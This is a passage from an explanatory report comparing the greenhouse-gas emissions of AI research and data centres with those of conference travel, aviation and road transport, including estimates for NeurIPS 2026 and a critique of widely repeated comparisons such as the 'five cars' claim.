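Half a year therefore comes to between 2.4 and 6.7 tonnes. A trip of 4 to 5 tonnes exceeds that in many laboratories, but not in one that uses a lot of consumables and draws power from a coal-fired grid. A trip of 2 to 3 tonnes might not exceed it in any. The comparison also leaves out buildings, general electricity and equipment. ISTA's full footprint works out at about 17 tonnes per employee per year, and half of that, about 8.5 tonnes, is well above even the study's own figure for the trip.

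The result is a poor guide to groups that train AI models. ISTA's 1.4 tonnes for computing is an average over 1,165 employees, many of whom run no large computations, in a country that gets about 83% of its electricity from renewable sources. On the Virginia server, 1.4 tonnes corresponds to about 5,800 GPU-hours, which one researcher running eight GPUs continuously would use in a month. An AI researcher needs no chemicals or magnets but may use a hundred times as much computing as a colleague, so an average across an institute is not representative of either. Dobbelaere, one of the team, told the science news service idw that their course had only just begun to explore the impact of scientific computing.

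### AI conferences

A study of a computer science conference reached a similar result. *Toward a Sustainable Software Architecture Community* (2026) estimates that ICSA 2025, a software architecture conference in Odense, Denmark, caused 183 tonnes of emissions, or about 0.8 tonnes for each of the 229 people who attended in person. The paper concludes that sharing research in this field emits far more than doing it, but limits that conclusion to fields with moderate computing needs.

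AI conferences are much larger. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls the current AI conference model unsustainable, counts 13,307 attendees at the largest, NeurIPS 2024 in Vancouver. It estimates the flights of 3,836 first authors from their institutions, many of them in Asia and Europe. First authors made up less than a third of attendees, so their flights are only part of the total. For ICML and ICLR, two other leading conferences, the paper finds that transport causes most of the emissions and that emissions from authors with accepted papers more than quadrupled in five years. Much of that growth reflects the rising number of papers, since these conferences generally require an author of each one to attend.

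More than 24,000 scientists went to the American Geophysical Union's 2019 meeting in San Francisco, and their travel emitted about 69,000 tonnes, or 2.9 tonnes each, according to research cited in *Estimating, monitoring and minimizing the travel footprint* (2020). At that rate, NeurIPS 2024 would have emitted about 39,000 tonnes. But the same paper found that the lowest and highest estimates for a single meeting differed by a factor of five, depending on the assumptions about flights, so totals from different studies are hard to compare unless they used the same assumptions.

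Omitting hotels and food makes much less difference. *Estimating and reducing the carbon footprint of academic travel* (2025) estimates that catering, accommodation and ground transport together account for 4 to 10% of a conference's emissions.

### Regional hubs and remote attendance

A small number of long flights cause most of a conference's emissions, so replacing those flights saves the most. For the geophysics meeting, remote attendance by the 36% of people with the highest emissions would have cut the total by 76%. Moving the meeting within the United States would have saved far less, because San Francisco's total was only about 11% higher than that of Detroit, the large American city with the lowest total.

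Splitting a conference between several cities lets people attend in person without crossing an ocean. Kapoor, Ružičková and colleagues calculated that two European sites would cut EUROMAR's emissions by about 25%. They cite an earlier study that predicted a one-third saving from sites in Japan, Europe and the United States. Another study they cite estimated that three hubs would save up to 80% for a conference normally held in the United States. The differences probably depend on who attends. More than 80% of EUROMAR's participants usually come from Europe, so a second European site replaces few long flights.

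Moving a conference entirely online cuts emissions the most. Kapoor, Ružičková and colleagues cite a 200-fold reduction for a political science conference and a 3,000-fold reduction for an astronomy one. Even by their high figure for video calls, a full day online emits only 1.6 kilograms per person. But some benefits of a conference are hard to reproduce online. In a German survey they cite, 8% of postdoctoral researchers had received a job offer as a result of attending a conference.

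Where rail is practical, people can also reduce emissions by taking the train to conferences instead of flying. For journeys from Frankfurt, Vienna, Paris and Lyon to three EUROMAR venues, the study found that the train emitted 75 to 95% less than flying, even including emissions from building the railways.

### An estimate for NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has adopted the hub model for 2026. Its main site, in Sydney, opens on 6 December, and satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris open three days later. VDURA, a data-storage vendor, forecasts around 8,000 attendees in Atlanta in its event listing *NeurIPS 2026 (Atlanta)* (2026), and gives the same figure for Paris. The estimate below assumes 5,000 to 10,000 attendees in Sydney.

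| Site | Attendees | Tonnes CO2e per person | Total (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 8,000 | 0.8–1.3 | 6,400–10,400 |
| Atlanta | 8,000 | 1.0–2.5 | 8,000–20,000 |
| Sydney | 5,000–10,000 | 1.5–3.5 | 7,500–35,000 |
| All three | 21,000–26,000 | | about 22,000–65,000 |

The Paris range runs from ICSA's average to EUROMAR's. Atlanta's upper limit is just below the average for the geophysics meeting, because many Europeans and Asians can now go elsewhere. Sydney's range allows for a mix of Australians, visitors from East Asia at about 2 tonnes each, and Europeans at about 4 tonnes each. Taking the middle of every range gives roughly 40,000 tonnes.

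Sydney accounts for most of the uncertainty because its attendance is unknown and it is far from nearly everyone. The total also depends on how many people attend their nearest site, which the rules don't guarantee they can do. According to *Navigating NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026), each paper's presenter states a preferred city, but a partly random process allocates places at any site that fills up. A researcher from London who hoped to take the train to Paris could end up presenting in Sydney, and an economy return flight there emits about 4 tonnes.

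Holding NeurIPS at three sites may not reduce its total emissions. The middle estimate for 2026 is about 1.7 tonnes per person, well below the geophysics meeting's 2.9, but the total is about the same as the 39,000 tonnes estimated for NeurIPS 2024. If the new sites attract people who would otherwise have stayed at home, the larger attendance could cancel the saving from shorter flights.

### One researcher's year

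Travel and computing emissions are easier to compare for one person. Suppose an AI researcher in London flies economy to one five-day conference in Los Angeles and uses 5,000 GPU-hours during the year on the Virginia server.

| Item | Calculation | CO2e (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight | 17,800 km, with non-CO2 effects | 2,075 |
| Hotel and venue | 5 nights × 15 kg, plus 10 kg | 85 |
| Experiments | 5,000 GPU-hours × 0.24 kg | 1,200 |
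| Total | | 3,360 |

The trip accounts for 64% of the total. The budget leaves out food, since the researcher would have eaten at home too. To find the point at which computing overtakes the trip, divide the trip's emissions by the emissions per GPU-hour:

Break-even = 2,160 / 0.24 = 9,000 GPU-hours

That is one eight-GPU server running for 47 days. A researcher who also used a coding agent as heavily as Hausfather did, emitting 370 kilograms a year, would break even at about 7,500 GPU-hours.

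Both the grid and the way of counting the flight can move this point a long way, as the next table shows.

| Trip | Sweden (GPU-hours) | Virginia (GPU-hours) | Poland (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, fuel only | 31,000 | 5,500 | 2,600 |
| Economy, with non-CO2 effects | 51,000 | 9,000 | 4,300 |
| 4.5 tonnes, as in the NMR study | 106,000 | 19,000 | 8,900 |
| Business class, with non-CO2 effects | 144,000 | 25,000 | 12,000 |

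The break-even point between emissions from computing and from flights differs by a factor of about 12 between the Swedish and Polish electricity grids. Counting contrails changes it by a factor of about 1.6, so for a researcher who wants to know whether their computing or their flights emit more, it makes sense to find out first where their GPUs are.

Scientists in a German survey cited by Kapoor, Ružičková and colleagues attended an average of three conferences in 2019. Doctoral students averaged 2.2 and group leaders 4.8. Three trips to Los Angeles would raise the Virginia break-even to 27,000 GPU-hours, though most conferences are closer to home.

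A single long flight emits far more than a year of tests that use a few hundred GPU-hours, but training large models can emit more than the flight. An average OLMo development run took about 840 GPU-hours, so eleven of them would emit as much as the Los Angeles trip. Together, OLMo's development runs emitted as much as 74 such trips.

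## Comparing the totals for AI and transport

The calculation for one project can also be done for the whole world, but the data on AI are much poorer than the data on transport. Airlines know how much fuel they burn, but nobody meters AI's electricity separately. Its total has to come from estimates for all data centres, which also store files, stream video and run company software.

### From data centres to AI

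Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. A United Nations University study puts the total slightly lower, at 448 TWh, and the resulting emissions at 189 million tonnes of CO2, according to WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*. That is 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies about 175 million today, or 0.36 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

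AI used an estimated 15 to 20% of data-centre electricity in 2024, according to VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025). The IEA's growth rate implies that data centres used about 415 TWh that year, so AI used 62 to 83 TWh. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If electricity use for all AI computing grew at that rate, it reached 93 to 124 TWh in 2025 and produced 34 to 52 million tonnes of CO2.

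*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) gives a wider range of 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes for the same year. De Vries-Gao started from his earlier estimate of the power that AI hardware needs, up to about 23 gigawatts in 2025 (a gigawatt is a million kilowatts). He then applied figures for emissions and water use per kilowatt-hour, drawing on scientific data and large technology companies' sustainability reports.

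The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much electricity AI uses. The top of the range is 2.45 times the bottom, and his range for water has the same ratio, so both ends probably assume the same emissions and water use per kilowatt-hour and differ only in the amount of electricity. Hardware drawing 23 gigawatts all year would use 201 TWh, so the upper figure implies about 0.40 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the lower figure corresponds to 82 TWh, or an average of 9.4 gigawatts.

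The upper end is hard to reconcile with the IEA's total. All data centres together drew 47.4 gigawatts in 2024, according to EHN's *Lack of big tech transparency hides reality of data center environmental costs*. For AI to use 201 TWh in 2025, its share of data-centre electricity would have had to rise from at most 20% to 41% in one year. The 23-gigawatt figure may be closer to a peak than to an average, since companies install new chips throughout the year and don't run them all at full power. The lower end seems too low, because it would mean that AI used about 82 TWh in 2025, slightly less than the high estimate for 2024, despite the rapid growth of AI-focused sites. The range of 34 to 52 million tonnes therefore seems more likely than either extreme.

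The emissions rate is uncertain too. De Vries-Gao had to apply general data-centre figures to AI because operators don't separate AI from other work in their environmental reports. Many don't disclose enough to determine even the overall performance of their data centres. An average rate understates AI's emissions if AI servers are more often in new buildings with their own gas turbines, and overstates them if operators place the servers near hydroelectric dams. De Vries-Gao wants governments to require operators to publish separate figures for AI.

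### Aviation and road transport

Airlines emitted 942 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, up from 882 million in 2023, according to *2024 Aviation Emissions* (2025), a note from IATA, the airlines' trade association. The consultancy IBA estimates 960 million tonnes for 2025, according to AIN's *IBA Shows Aviation Carbon Intensity Down but Total Emissions Still Rising* (2026). IATA's *Global Outlook for Air Transport* (2026) estimates that airlines used 4.4% more fuel in 2025 than in 2024, which would bring emissions to about 983 million tonnes. These two estimates for 2025 differ by about 2%, while the estimates for AI differ by more than a factor of two.

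Road transport emits several times more. ATAG's *Aviation and climate change*, a fact sheet from another aviation industry body, attributes 11% of the world's 57.1 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 to road vehicles, or about 6.3 billion tonnes of CO2e. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that electric vehicle sales have held back demand for road fuel, so the total has probably changed little since 2023.

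The table compares these totals, using 970 million tonnes for aviation.

| Activity | Emissions (million tonnes) | Relative to aviation | Relative to road transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, de Vries-Gao's lower figure | 33 | 3% | 0.5% |
| AI, from the IEA's growth rates | 34–52 | 4–5% | 0.5–0.8% |
| AI, de Vries-Gao's upper figure | 80 | 8% | 1.3% |
| All data centres | 175–189 | 18–19% | 3% |
| Aviation | 970 | 100% | 15% |
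| Road transport (2023) | 6,300 | 650% | 100% |

Global energy-related CO2 emissions were 38.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). AI caused about 0.1 to 0.2% of that and aviation about 2.5%.

The aviation figure covers only the CO2 from burning fuel. Multiplying it by 1.7 to include contrails and other effects at altitude would reduce AI's total to between 2 and 5% of aviation's. The figure also omits emissions from producing the fuel. IATA's *Net Zero Progress Report 2024* uses a baseline of 89 grams of CO2e per megajoule for jet fuel's whole life cycle. A kilogram of jet fuel contains about 43 megajoules, so its life-cycle emissions are about 3.8 kilograms, a fifth more than the 3.16 kilograms from burning it. The AI estimates cover electricity but not making the chips or constructing the buildings.

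These totals also mix optional and essential uses. Aviation includes cargo and medical evacuations as well as holidays, and road transport includes buses, ambulances and food deliveries. AI computing includes fraud detection and weather forecasting as well as entertainment. Comparing totals therefore shows how much each industry emits relative to the others, but not how much each could cut without real loss.

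IATA's *Global Outlook for Air Transport* (2025) overstates emissions from AI and data centres when it attributes 2.5 to 3.7% of global greenhouse gas emissions to them. That share would put them well ahead of aviation instead of behind it. With ATAG's world total, it would mean 1.4 to 2.1 billion tonnes, or 2.9 to 4.4 kilograms for every kilowatt-hour that data centres used in 2025, while even a coal plant emits only a little over one kilogram per kilowatt-hour.

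### How much of the total is research

The AI totals include research, meaning development runs, final training and evaluation, but most of the computing is for other uses, such as answering users, ranking search results and choosing advertisements. Leading companies don't publish how they divide their electricity between research and these other uses, so any global figure for research depends on assumptions.

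If research uses 10 to 50% of AI's electricity, de Vries-Gao's range implies emissions of 3 to 40 million tonnes a year from research. Both percentages are guesses. The low one would be more plausible if most AI chips serve large consumer products, and the high one if most belong to companies competing to build better models.

Another approach starts from OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2025, which was about $9 billion according to the investor documents behind Epoch AI's estimates. The table converts this spending into emissions and then scales the result up to the world.

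| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research computing | $9 billion | $9 billion | Company projection |
| Price of an H100 GPU-hour | $2.50 | $1.49 | Assumed rental prices |
| GPU-hours | 3.6 billion | 6.0 billion | Spending divided by price |
| CO2e per GPU-hour | 0.29 kg | 0.60 kg | Full power, PUE of 1.2, 0.35 kg per kWh; the high figure adds other hardware |
| OpenAI's research emissions | 1.1 million tonnes | 3.6 million tonnes | GPU-hours multiplied by emissions |
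| World AI research relative to OpenAI's | 3 times | 10 times | Guess |
| World AI research emissions | 3 million tonnes | 36 million tonnes | |

The last multiplier is the weakest assumption because it has to cover Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, the Chinese developers and every university, none of which publishes a comparable figure. The high estimate also uses the least favourable value at every step and assumes that rented GPUs are never idle.

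The two approaches give almost the same range, but ranges this wide would probably overlap even if one of them were badly wrong. At a middle value of about 10 million tonnes, emissions from AI research would equal about 1% of aviation's CO2 emissions, and the full range is 0.3% to 4%.

Public information covers very little of this computing. Wang and colleagues attribute 60,000 tonnes to the open models on Hugging Face over several years, which is 2% of the low global estimate for a single year. Grok 4's final run, by the higher estimate, would be about 5% of that same global figure. If the global range is roughly right, a few companies' unpublished experiments and training runs cause most of the emissions from AI research.

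A researcher who uses 5,000 GPU-hours a year can emit more by flying to one distant conference than by running experiments. For the field as a whole, though, computing emits much more than conference travel. Travel to NeurIPS 2026 will cause roughly 40,000 tonnes of emissions, so even 3 million tonnes from research would equal 75 conferences of that size. The typical conference visitor has access to far less computing than a leading company's research team, and an average across the field doesn't show that gap.

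Research is probably a shrinking share of AI's electricity use. According to the IEA, major AI providers had about three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. OpenAI's projected research spending grew by 80% from 2024 to 2025. Revenue is a poor measure of electricity use, but a gap this large suggests that the electricity used to serve users is growing faster than the electricity used for research. Research emissions can still rise while their share falls.

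### Growth and efficiency

The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. A year earlier, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 TWh, with separate scenarios for faster AI adoption, better efficiency and equipment shortages. In the latest forecast, AI-focused data centres triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030. If electricity use by all AI also tripled, from a starting point of 93 to 124 TWh, it would reach 280 to 370 TWh in 2030. At today's 0.36 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour, that would cause about 100 to 135 million tonnes of emissions, equal to 10 to 14% of aviation's current total.

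The 350 million tonnes projected for all data centres by 2035 would be more than a third of aviation's current emissions, but only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will double by 2030 but that their emissions will not double until 2035. Unless demand stops growing after 2030, each kilowatt-hour will have to become cleaner for this to happen. The United Nations University study projects a faster rise, with pollution from data centres doubling in four years.

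Aviation's emissions grew by more tonnes than data centres' did in 2025, although AI's percentage growth was larger. The 4.4% rise in airline fuel use added about 41 million tonnes of CO2, while data centres added about 70 TWh of demand, or 25 to 30 million tonnes. In 2026, data centres are probably adding more than airlines. They are still expanding, while IATA expects airlines to use no more fuel than in 2025 because the crisis around the Strait of Hormuz has raised the price of jet fuel by almost 70%.

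This growth comes as other emissions may be levelling off. Global CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*, as reported in Carbon Brief (Evans, 2026). A rising source matters more in that setting because it offsets cuts elsewhere. However, an existing data centre's emissions, unlike an aircraft's, fall whenever its grid gets cleaner. IATA estimates that sustainable aviation fuel, the industry's main substitute for fossil jet fuel, will make up only 0.8% of airline fuel in 2026.

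The projections depend on two opposing trends. Energy per task is falling tenfold each year, according to the IEA, while use is shifting to tasks that need much more energy. Simple text queries are now a minor part of demand. Answering every conventional internet search with a short AI-generated text would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume.

The IEA's growth figures allow a rough estimate of how much the workload has increased. If the tenfold efficiency gain applied to everything AI-focused data centres do, the 50% rise in their electricity use would mean they did 15 times as much work as the year before (1.5 × 10). If the number of users tripled, the work per user rose about fivefold. The real figures will differ because these sites also train models, but greater efficiency hasn't been enough to reduce total consumption.

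Research may respond to efficiency in much the same way. If each experiment needs a tenth of the computing, a team with a fixed GPU budget can run ten times as many and use the same amount of electricity. Its emissions fall only if it decides it has run enough experiments.

AI also affects energy use outside data centres, and those effects could be larger than its own consumption. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if industry adopted them widely. That is 3% of the world's final energy consumption and nearly four times the 950 TWh that data centres are projected to use in 2030. But if AI speeds up economic growth, the IEA expects this to raise energy demand by 1 to 4%, which could cancel the saving. A comparison of direct emissions should exclude both effects, which are also too speculative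 to count in AI's total.

### Water

De Vries-Gao estimates that AI used between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres of water in 2025, counting both cooling and power stations. Dividing this by the electricity use implied by his carbon estimates gives about 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. That is higher than Morrison and colleagues assumed for the power supply of either of their sites, but not implausible.

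Most of the dispute over data centres' water use is about the water consumed by the power stations that supply them. The IEA estimated that all data centres used 560 billion litres of water in 2023, but de Vries-Gao argues that their indirect use, through electricity generation, was probably three to four times the official figure. Google declined to report this indirect use for its Gemini model because it doesn't fully control how much water power plants consume. According to VU Amsterdam's summary, de Vries-Gao replies that companies already have to report the CO2 from the electricity they buy, though they don't control those plants either. His argument for including this water in a total is convincing, because the company's demand causes the water use whoever operates the plant.

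Another study gives much higher figures. A team led by Fengqi You at Cornell University projects that data centres in the United States would add 24 to 44 million tonnes of CO2 a year through the end of the decade and use 731 to 1,125 billion litres of water, according to E&E News' *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*. The growth of AI explains only part of the difference from de Vries-Gao. The Cornell figures work out to 26 to 30 litres of water per kilogram of CO2, compared with fewer than 10 for de Vries-Gao's. The two studies evidently count water differently, so it would be a mistake to add their results together or use them to measure growth.

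The choice of comparison also affects how large the numbers seem. VU Amsterdam notes that AI's water use is of the same order as all the bottled water people drink in a year. The Cornell team compared its range with the household water use of 6 to 10 million Americans. By that conversion, de Vries-Gao's estimate for AI worldwide equals the household use of roughly 3 to 6 million Americans. Both comparisons are accurate, but bottled water is a tiny part of the water people use.

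None of these totals reflects how scarce water is where data centres use it. Cars and aircraft use almost no water directly, but extracting and refining oil and growing crops for biofuel require it. The emissions totals for aviation and roads don't include this water use.

### Air pollution and noise

Many developers in the United States plan to burn gas at their data centres because a grid connection would take too long. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas power may supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that land clearing or construction has begun at only about a fifth of the American projects, so a large part of this capacity may never be built.

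The IEA finds that developers of onsite power have to build 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, because demand from AI servers can swing by more than half within a second and turbines need maintenance. If the 15 to 27 gigawatts are installed capacity, they could supply about 9 to 21 gigawatts of steady demand. At the 0.49 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed for gas power, meeting that demand would emit roughly 40 to 90 million tonnes a year, about as much as de Vries-Gao estimates for all AI in 2025.

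Gas turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles. The harm depends on the filters, the weather and the number of people downwind. A turbine near a city, like those xAI used in Memphis, affects more people than one in a desert. Most data centres still draw their power from the grid, so the pollution occurs at power stations that may be far away. EHN reports that 42% of Americans live within five miles of an existing or planned data centre, but this doesn't mean they all breathe polluted air because of one.

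Road vehicles release their exhaust at street level, near pedestrians and homes, so a tonne of nitrogen oxides from city traffic will usually harm more people than a tonne from a remote power station. Their tyres and brakes also produce particles, even on electric cars. Aircraft pollute the air around airports as well as at altitude. Altiorem's *Airports and aviation emissions* describes an inventory of the world's 1,300 busiest airports that counts local air pollution alongside CO2.

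CO2 totals don't show who is exposed to the accompanying air pollution. An electric car charged from a coal-fired grid may save little carbon, but it moves the exhaust away from the street. A data centre that replaces grid electricity with its own gas turbines might cause about the same CO2 emissions but expose its neighbours to pollution previously emitted at a distant power plant.

Noise is even more local. Cooling fans and turbines at a data centre can run day and night and disturb people who live nearby. Traffic noise reaches people along the whole length of a busy road, and aircraft noise reaches those under a flight path many kilometres from the airport.

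## Judging published comparisons between AI and travel

Journalists and campaigners often reduce the comparison between AI and travel to a single claim, such as that a model emits as much as five cars. The arithmetic is usually correct, and most errors come from what each side of the comparison includes.

### A checklist

Five questions catch most of the problems:

1. Do both sides use the same functional unit?
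2. Do they draw the same boundary, for example around failed runs, hardware or contrails?
3. Do both figures describe the same year?
4. Does the comparison set a total against a total, or a share against a share?
5. Does it answer the question that someone is actually asking?

Many unit errors come from the word "flight", which can mean a seat or a whole aircraft. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, lists common claims about AI and does not dispute one that training a model emits as much as 200 flights from New York to San Francisco. If a flight means one passenger's return trip, at about 1 tonne, 200 flights would emit 200 tonnes, less than half of what training GPT-3 emitted. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, use 180 tonnes for a whole jet, so 200 flights would emit 36,000 tonnes, more than twice the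 highest published estimate for GPT-4's final training run.

Comparisons can use the same units but different boundaries. Epoch AI compares the energy used in Grok 4's final run with the energy used by a town of 4,000 Americans in a year. Most readers will think of the town's electricity, but Epoch AI's calculation uses all the energy Americans consume, including petrol and heating fuel. The electricity used in the run would meet the electricity demand of a much larger town. Many research papers don't give readers enough information to check the boundaries. According to *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research*, most report only GPU-hours, operations or model size.

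The claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search relies on sources from 14 years apart. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) traced it to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company and a 2009 Google blog post. Google had rebuilt its search technology in between. Of 100 news articles the researchers checked, 53 repeated the ratio or the accompanying figure of 3 watt-hours.

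Energy use can look small when it is given as a share of a large total. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, point out that training four of the company's large language models took less than 0.005% of its annual electricity. That percentage is tiny mainly because Google uses so much electricity. By their figures, the same training produced about 206 tonnes of emissions, as much as 172 passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back.

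Some comparisons pass nearly every test. *Primer* (2021), a paper on more efficient language models, reports that an automated search for a better model design emitted 2.06 tonnes, or 1.72 times one passenger's return trip between San Francisco and New York. A researcher could weigh that against a conference trip. The comparison is slightly uneven because the search's emissions figure was reduced to account for clean power Google bought, while the flight's figure has no similar reduction.

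### "Five cars"

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions of several language models and compared them with those of familiar activities. The table converts some of the paper's figures from pounds.

| Activity | CO2e (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| New York to San Francisco and back, one passenger | 0.9 |
| One car over its lifetime, including fuel | 57 |
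| Training one Transformer (big) model | 0.09 |
| Training one BERT model | 0.65 |
| Developing a language-analysis system, 4,789 runs | 36 |
| Automated architecture search | 284 |

The last figure is about five times the car's. In an architecture search, a program tries many designs for a model and keeps the best. Google researchers had used one to improve the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and reported that the search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues estimated its running time from that of the big Transformer, which needed 84 hours on eight GPUs for 300,000 steps. At that speed, the search would have taken 274,120 hours.

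Google's search tested its designs on a small stand-in task, so each step needed far less computing than the original estimate assumed. Patterson and colleagues, who included members of the team that ran the search, put its emissions at 3.2 tonnes. The original estimate was 88 times higher. Part of that gap comes from Google's efficient hardware and data centres. For an average organisation, the estimate was 18.7 times too high, which leaves about 15 tonnes, or a quarter of a car's lifetime emissions. Google had an interest in a low number, but it also had the records of the search, and Strubell contributed suggestions to the paper.

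The figure also changed meaning as it spread. Luccioni and colleagues, again including Strubell, found that a tweet of the table had drawn wide attention to the figure. MIT Technology Review then claimed in a headline that training a single AI model can emit as much as five cars. The article explained that emissions this high required an architecture search, and that training BERT without one emitted about as much as one passenger's return flight across the United States. Many later writers left out that explanation. In 2025, 9 of the 100 news articles in the sample still applied "five cars" to training a language model.

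Scientific journals made the same mistake. A 2021 review, *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT*, gave 284,019 kilograms as the emissions from training one model. In 2023, *Evidence-based clinical engineering* gave roughly the same figure for a "small" model and converted it into 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. *Why transparency matters for sustainable data centers and carbon-neutral artificial intelligence (AI)*, from October 2025, applied the "five cars" comparison to a model with 213 million parameters. That is the size of the big Transformer, whose training emitted 87 kilograms by the original estimate, about 3,000 times less than the 284,019 kilograms in the 2021 review.

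Developing a model can still use far more energy than training it. Patterson and colleagues measured the search's energy use at 7.5 megawatt-hours, about 250 times what it took to train the resulting medium-sized model on the same type of chip. But a search like this happens once and other developers can reuse the result, so its emissions shouldn't be added to those of every model trained afterwards.

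"Five cars" is now the wrong figure for training in general because it is far too high for most models, which are small, and far too low for the largest. Luccioni and colleagues cite 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 family, equivalent to about 22 and 200 cars.

### GPT-3 as 550 return flights

In 2023, WIRED's *The Generative AI Race Has a Dirty Secret* equated the emissions from training GPT-3 with those of one person making 550 return trips between New York and San Francisco.

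The training figure from Patterson and colleagues was fairly well supported. OpenAI had told them that each GPU drew 330 watts and that the data centre's PUE was 1.10. On those figures, 10,000 GPUs running for 14.8 days would use 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would emit 552 tonnes at the average US carbon intensity. The estimate covers only the final run, not development or the manufacture of the hardware.

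WIRED's number of flights implies about 1 tonne per trip, which is reasonable. Patterson and colleagues' own value of 1.2 tonnes would give 460 trips, and Strubell and colleagues' 0.9 tonnes would give 613. By the British method, an economy passenger on that route emits about 0.57 tonnes from fuel alone, which would give about 970 trips, or 0.97 tonnes with the effects at altitude, which would give about 570.

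The comparison fails because it uses the wrong functional unit, setting a product built for many customers against the travel of one imaginary person who crosses the United States 1,100 times. A fairer comparison would be with 550 people who each make one round trip, enough to fill about three jets in each direction. US airlines carried 925 million passengers in 2019, or about 2.5 million a day.

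Other writers didn't specify that their flight comparisons were per passenger. Masley collected more than twenty published statements about training emissions, including one from the website Analytics Vidhya that put GPT-3 at 500 times a New York–San Francisco "round trip flight". If that meant the emissions of the whole plane, the total would be 90,000 tonnes, about 160 times the actual estimate. Another site attributed the 284 tonnes from the architecture search to GPT-3, which is roughly half of what GPT-3's training emitted.

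### ChatGPT as 260 flights a month

Crimmins (2025), in *ChatGPT produces the same amount of CO2 emissions as 260 flights*, reported that the chatbot emits 260,930 kilograms of CO2 a month, the same as 260 flights from New York to London. This again implies about 1 tonne per flight, so "flight" must mean one passenger's seat. A Boeing 787-9 emits about 110 tonnes on that route, so 260 flights by the whole aircraft would emit around 29,000 tonnes.

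The emissions figure has a much bigger problem, which is that it leaves out the computing the model does to answer anyone. It comes from *Carbon Footprint of AI Tools*, a study by the web-hosting company KnownHost. KnownHost ran the addresses of 50 AI tools through an online calculator that estimates the emissions from loading a web page. The result for ChatGPT was 1.59 grams. KnownHost multiplied this by an estimate of the site's monthly visitors, about 164 million, as if each loaded one page a month.

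In the same study's ranking, Grok was the second-cleanest of the 50 tools, at 0.17 grams per page view, although training Grok 4 probably emitted more than training any other model with a published estimate. The worst tool was Rytr, a writing assistant, at 10.1 grams, presumably because its web page loaded a lot of data.

A rough estimate of the model's computing can start from the number of messages. *A token level framework for quantifying ChatGPT's environmental impacts* puts it at 2.5 billion a day in mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates 0.3 watt-hours for each:

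- 2.5 billion messages × 0.3 watt-hours = 750 megawatt-hours a day
- 750 × 30 days = 22,500 megawatt-hours a month
- 22,500 × 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour = about 7,900 tonnes a month

That is 30 times KnownHost's figure. The gap would have been smaller in January 2025, when ChatGPT had fewer users, but probably still large. In a later "cheat sheet" version of his essay, Masley adds shares of training, hardware and data transmission to reach 0.28 grams per prompt, which would bring the total to 21,000 tonnes.

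Only the original claim's conversion from tonnes to seats is correct. One website repeated the claim under the headline *ChatGPT's carbon footprint is astronomical and not sustainable* (2025), though the figure was almost certainly too low.

### AI as New York City

In December 2025, several news outlets, including the Irish Examiner (*AI boom has released same amount of CO2 in 2025*), reported that AI had emitted as much carbon dioxide that year as New York City. The claim comes from de Vries-Gao, who was more cautious. He compared his estimate for AI, 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes, with the city's 52.2 million and said the two were in the same range. In VU Amsterdam's announcement, he said that AI "could" end up with a footprint comparable to that of a major city.

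This comparison does well on the checklist. It compares one annual total with another, and the city's figure clearly covers a whole city rather than a single passenger. However, AI's figure is for 2025 and the city's is for 2023. The NYC Mayor's Office of Climate and Environmental Justice's *2023 GHG Inventory* (2025) describes 2023 as extremely mild, which would have reduced emissions from heating.

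The city's total also depends on what is counted. The usual inventory includes emissions from activity within the five boroughs, imported electricity and exported waste, but not from goods that residents buy from elsewhere. New York State's method adds gas that leaks on its way to the city and measures warming over 20 years. The mayor's climate office, in its *New York City Citywide CLCPA Inventory (2005-2021)* (2023), puts the city's emissions 54 to 68% higher under this method. That would raise the total from 52.2 million tonnes to between 80 and 88 million, above the highest figure for AI. But AI's total would also rise under this method, because many data centres run on gas power.

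The two ends of de Vries-Gao's range reflect AI's estimated power demand at the start of 2025 and its possible demand at the end. If demand rose steadily during the year, AI emitted about 56 million tonnes. The IEA's growth rates imply 34 to 52 million. These estimates support saying that AI and New York City emit similar amounts, but not that AI emits more.

eWeek's *AI Surge in 2025 Generated As Much CO2 As NYC* (2025) also compared AI with flying, and reported that AI's emissions could equal more than 8% of aviation's. It used only the top of the range. The bottom would be about 3%. Neither comparison says much about research.

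### One conference against GPT-4

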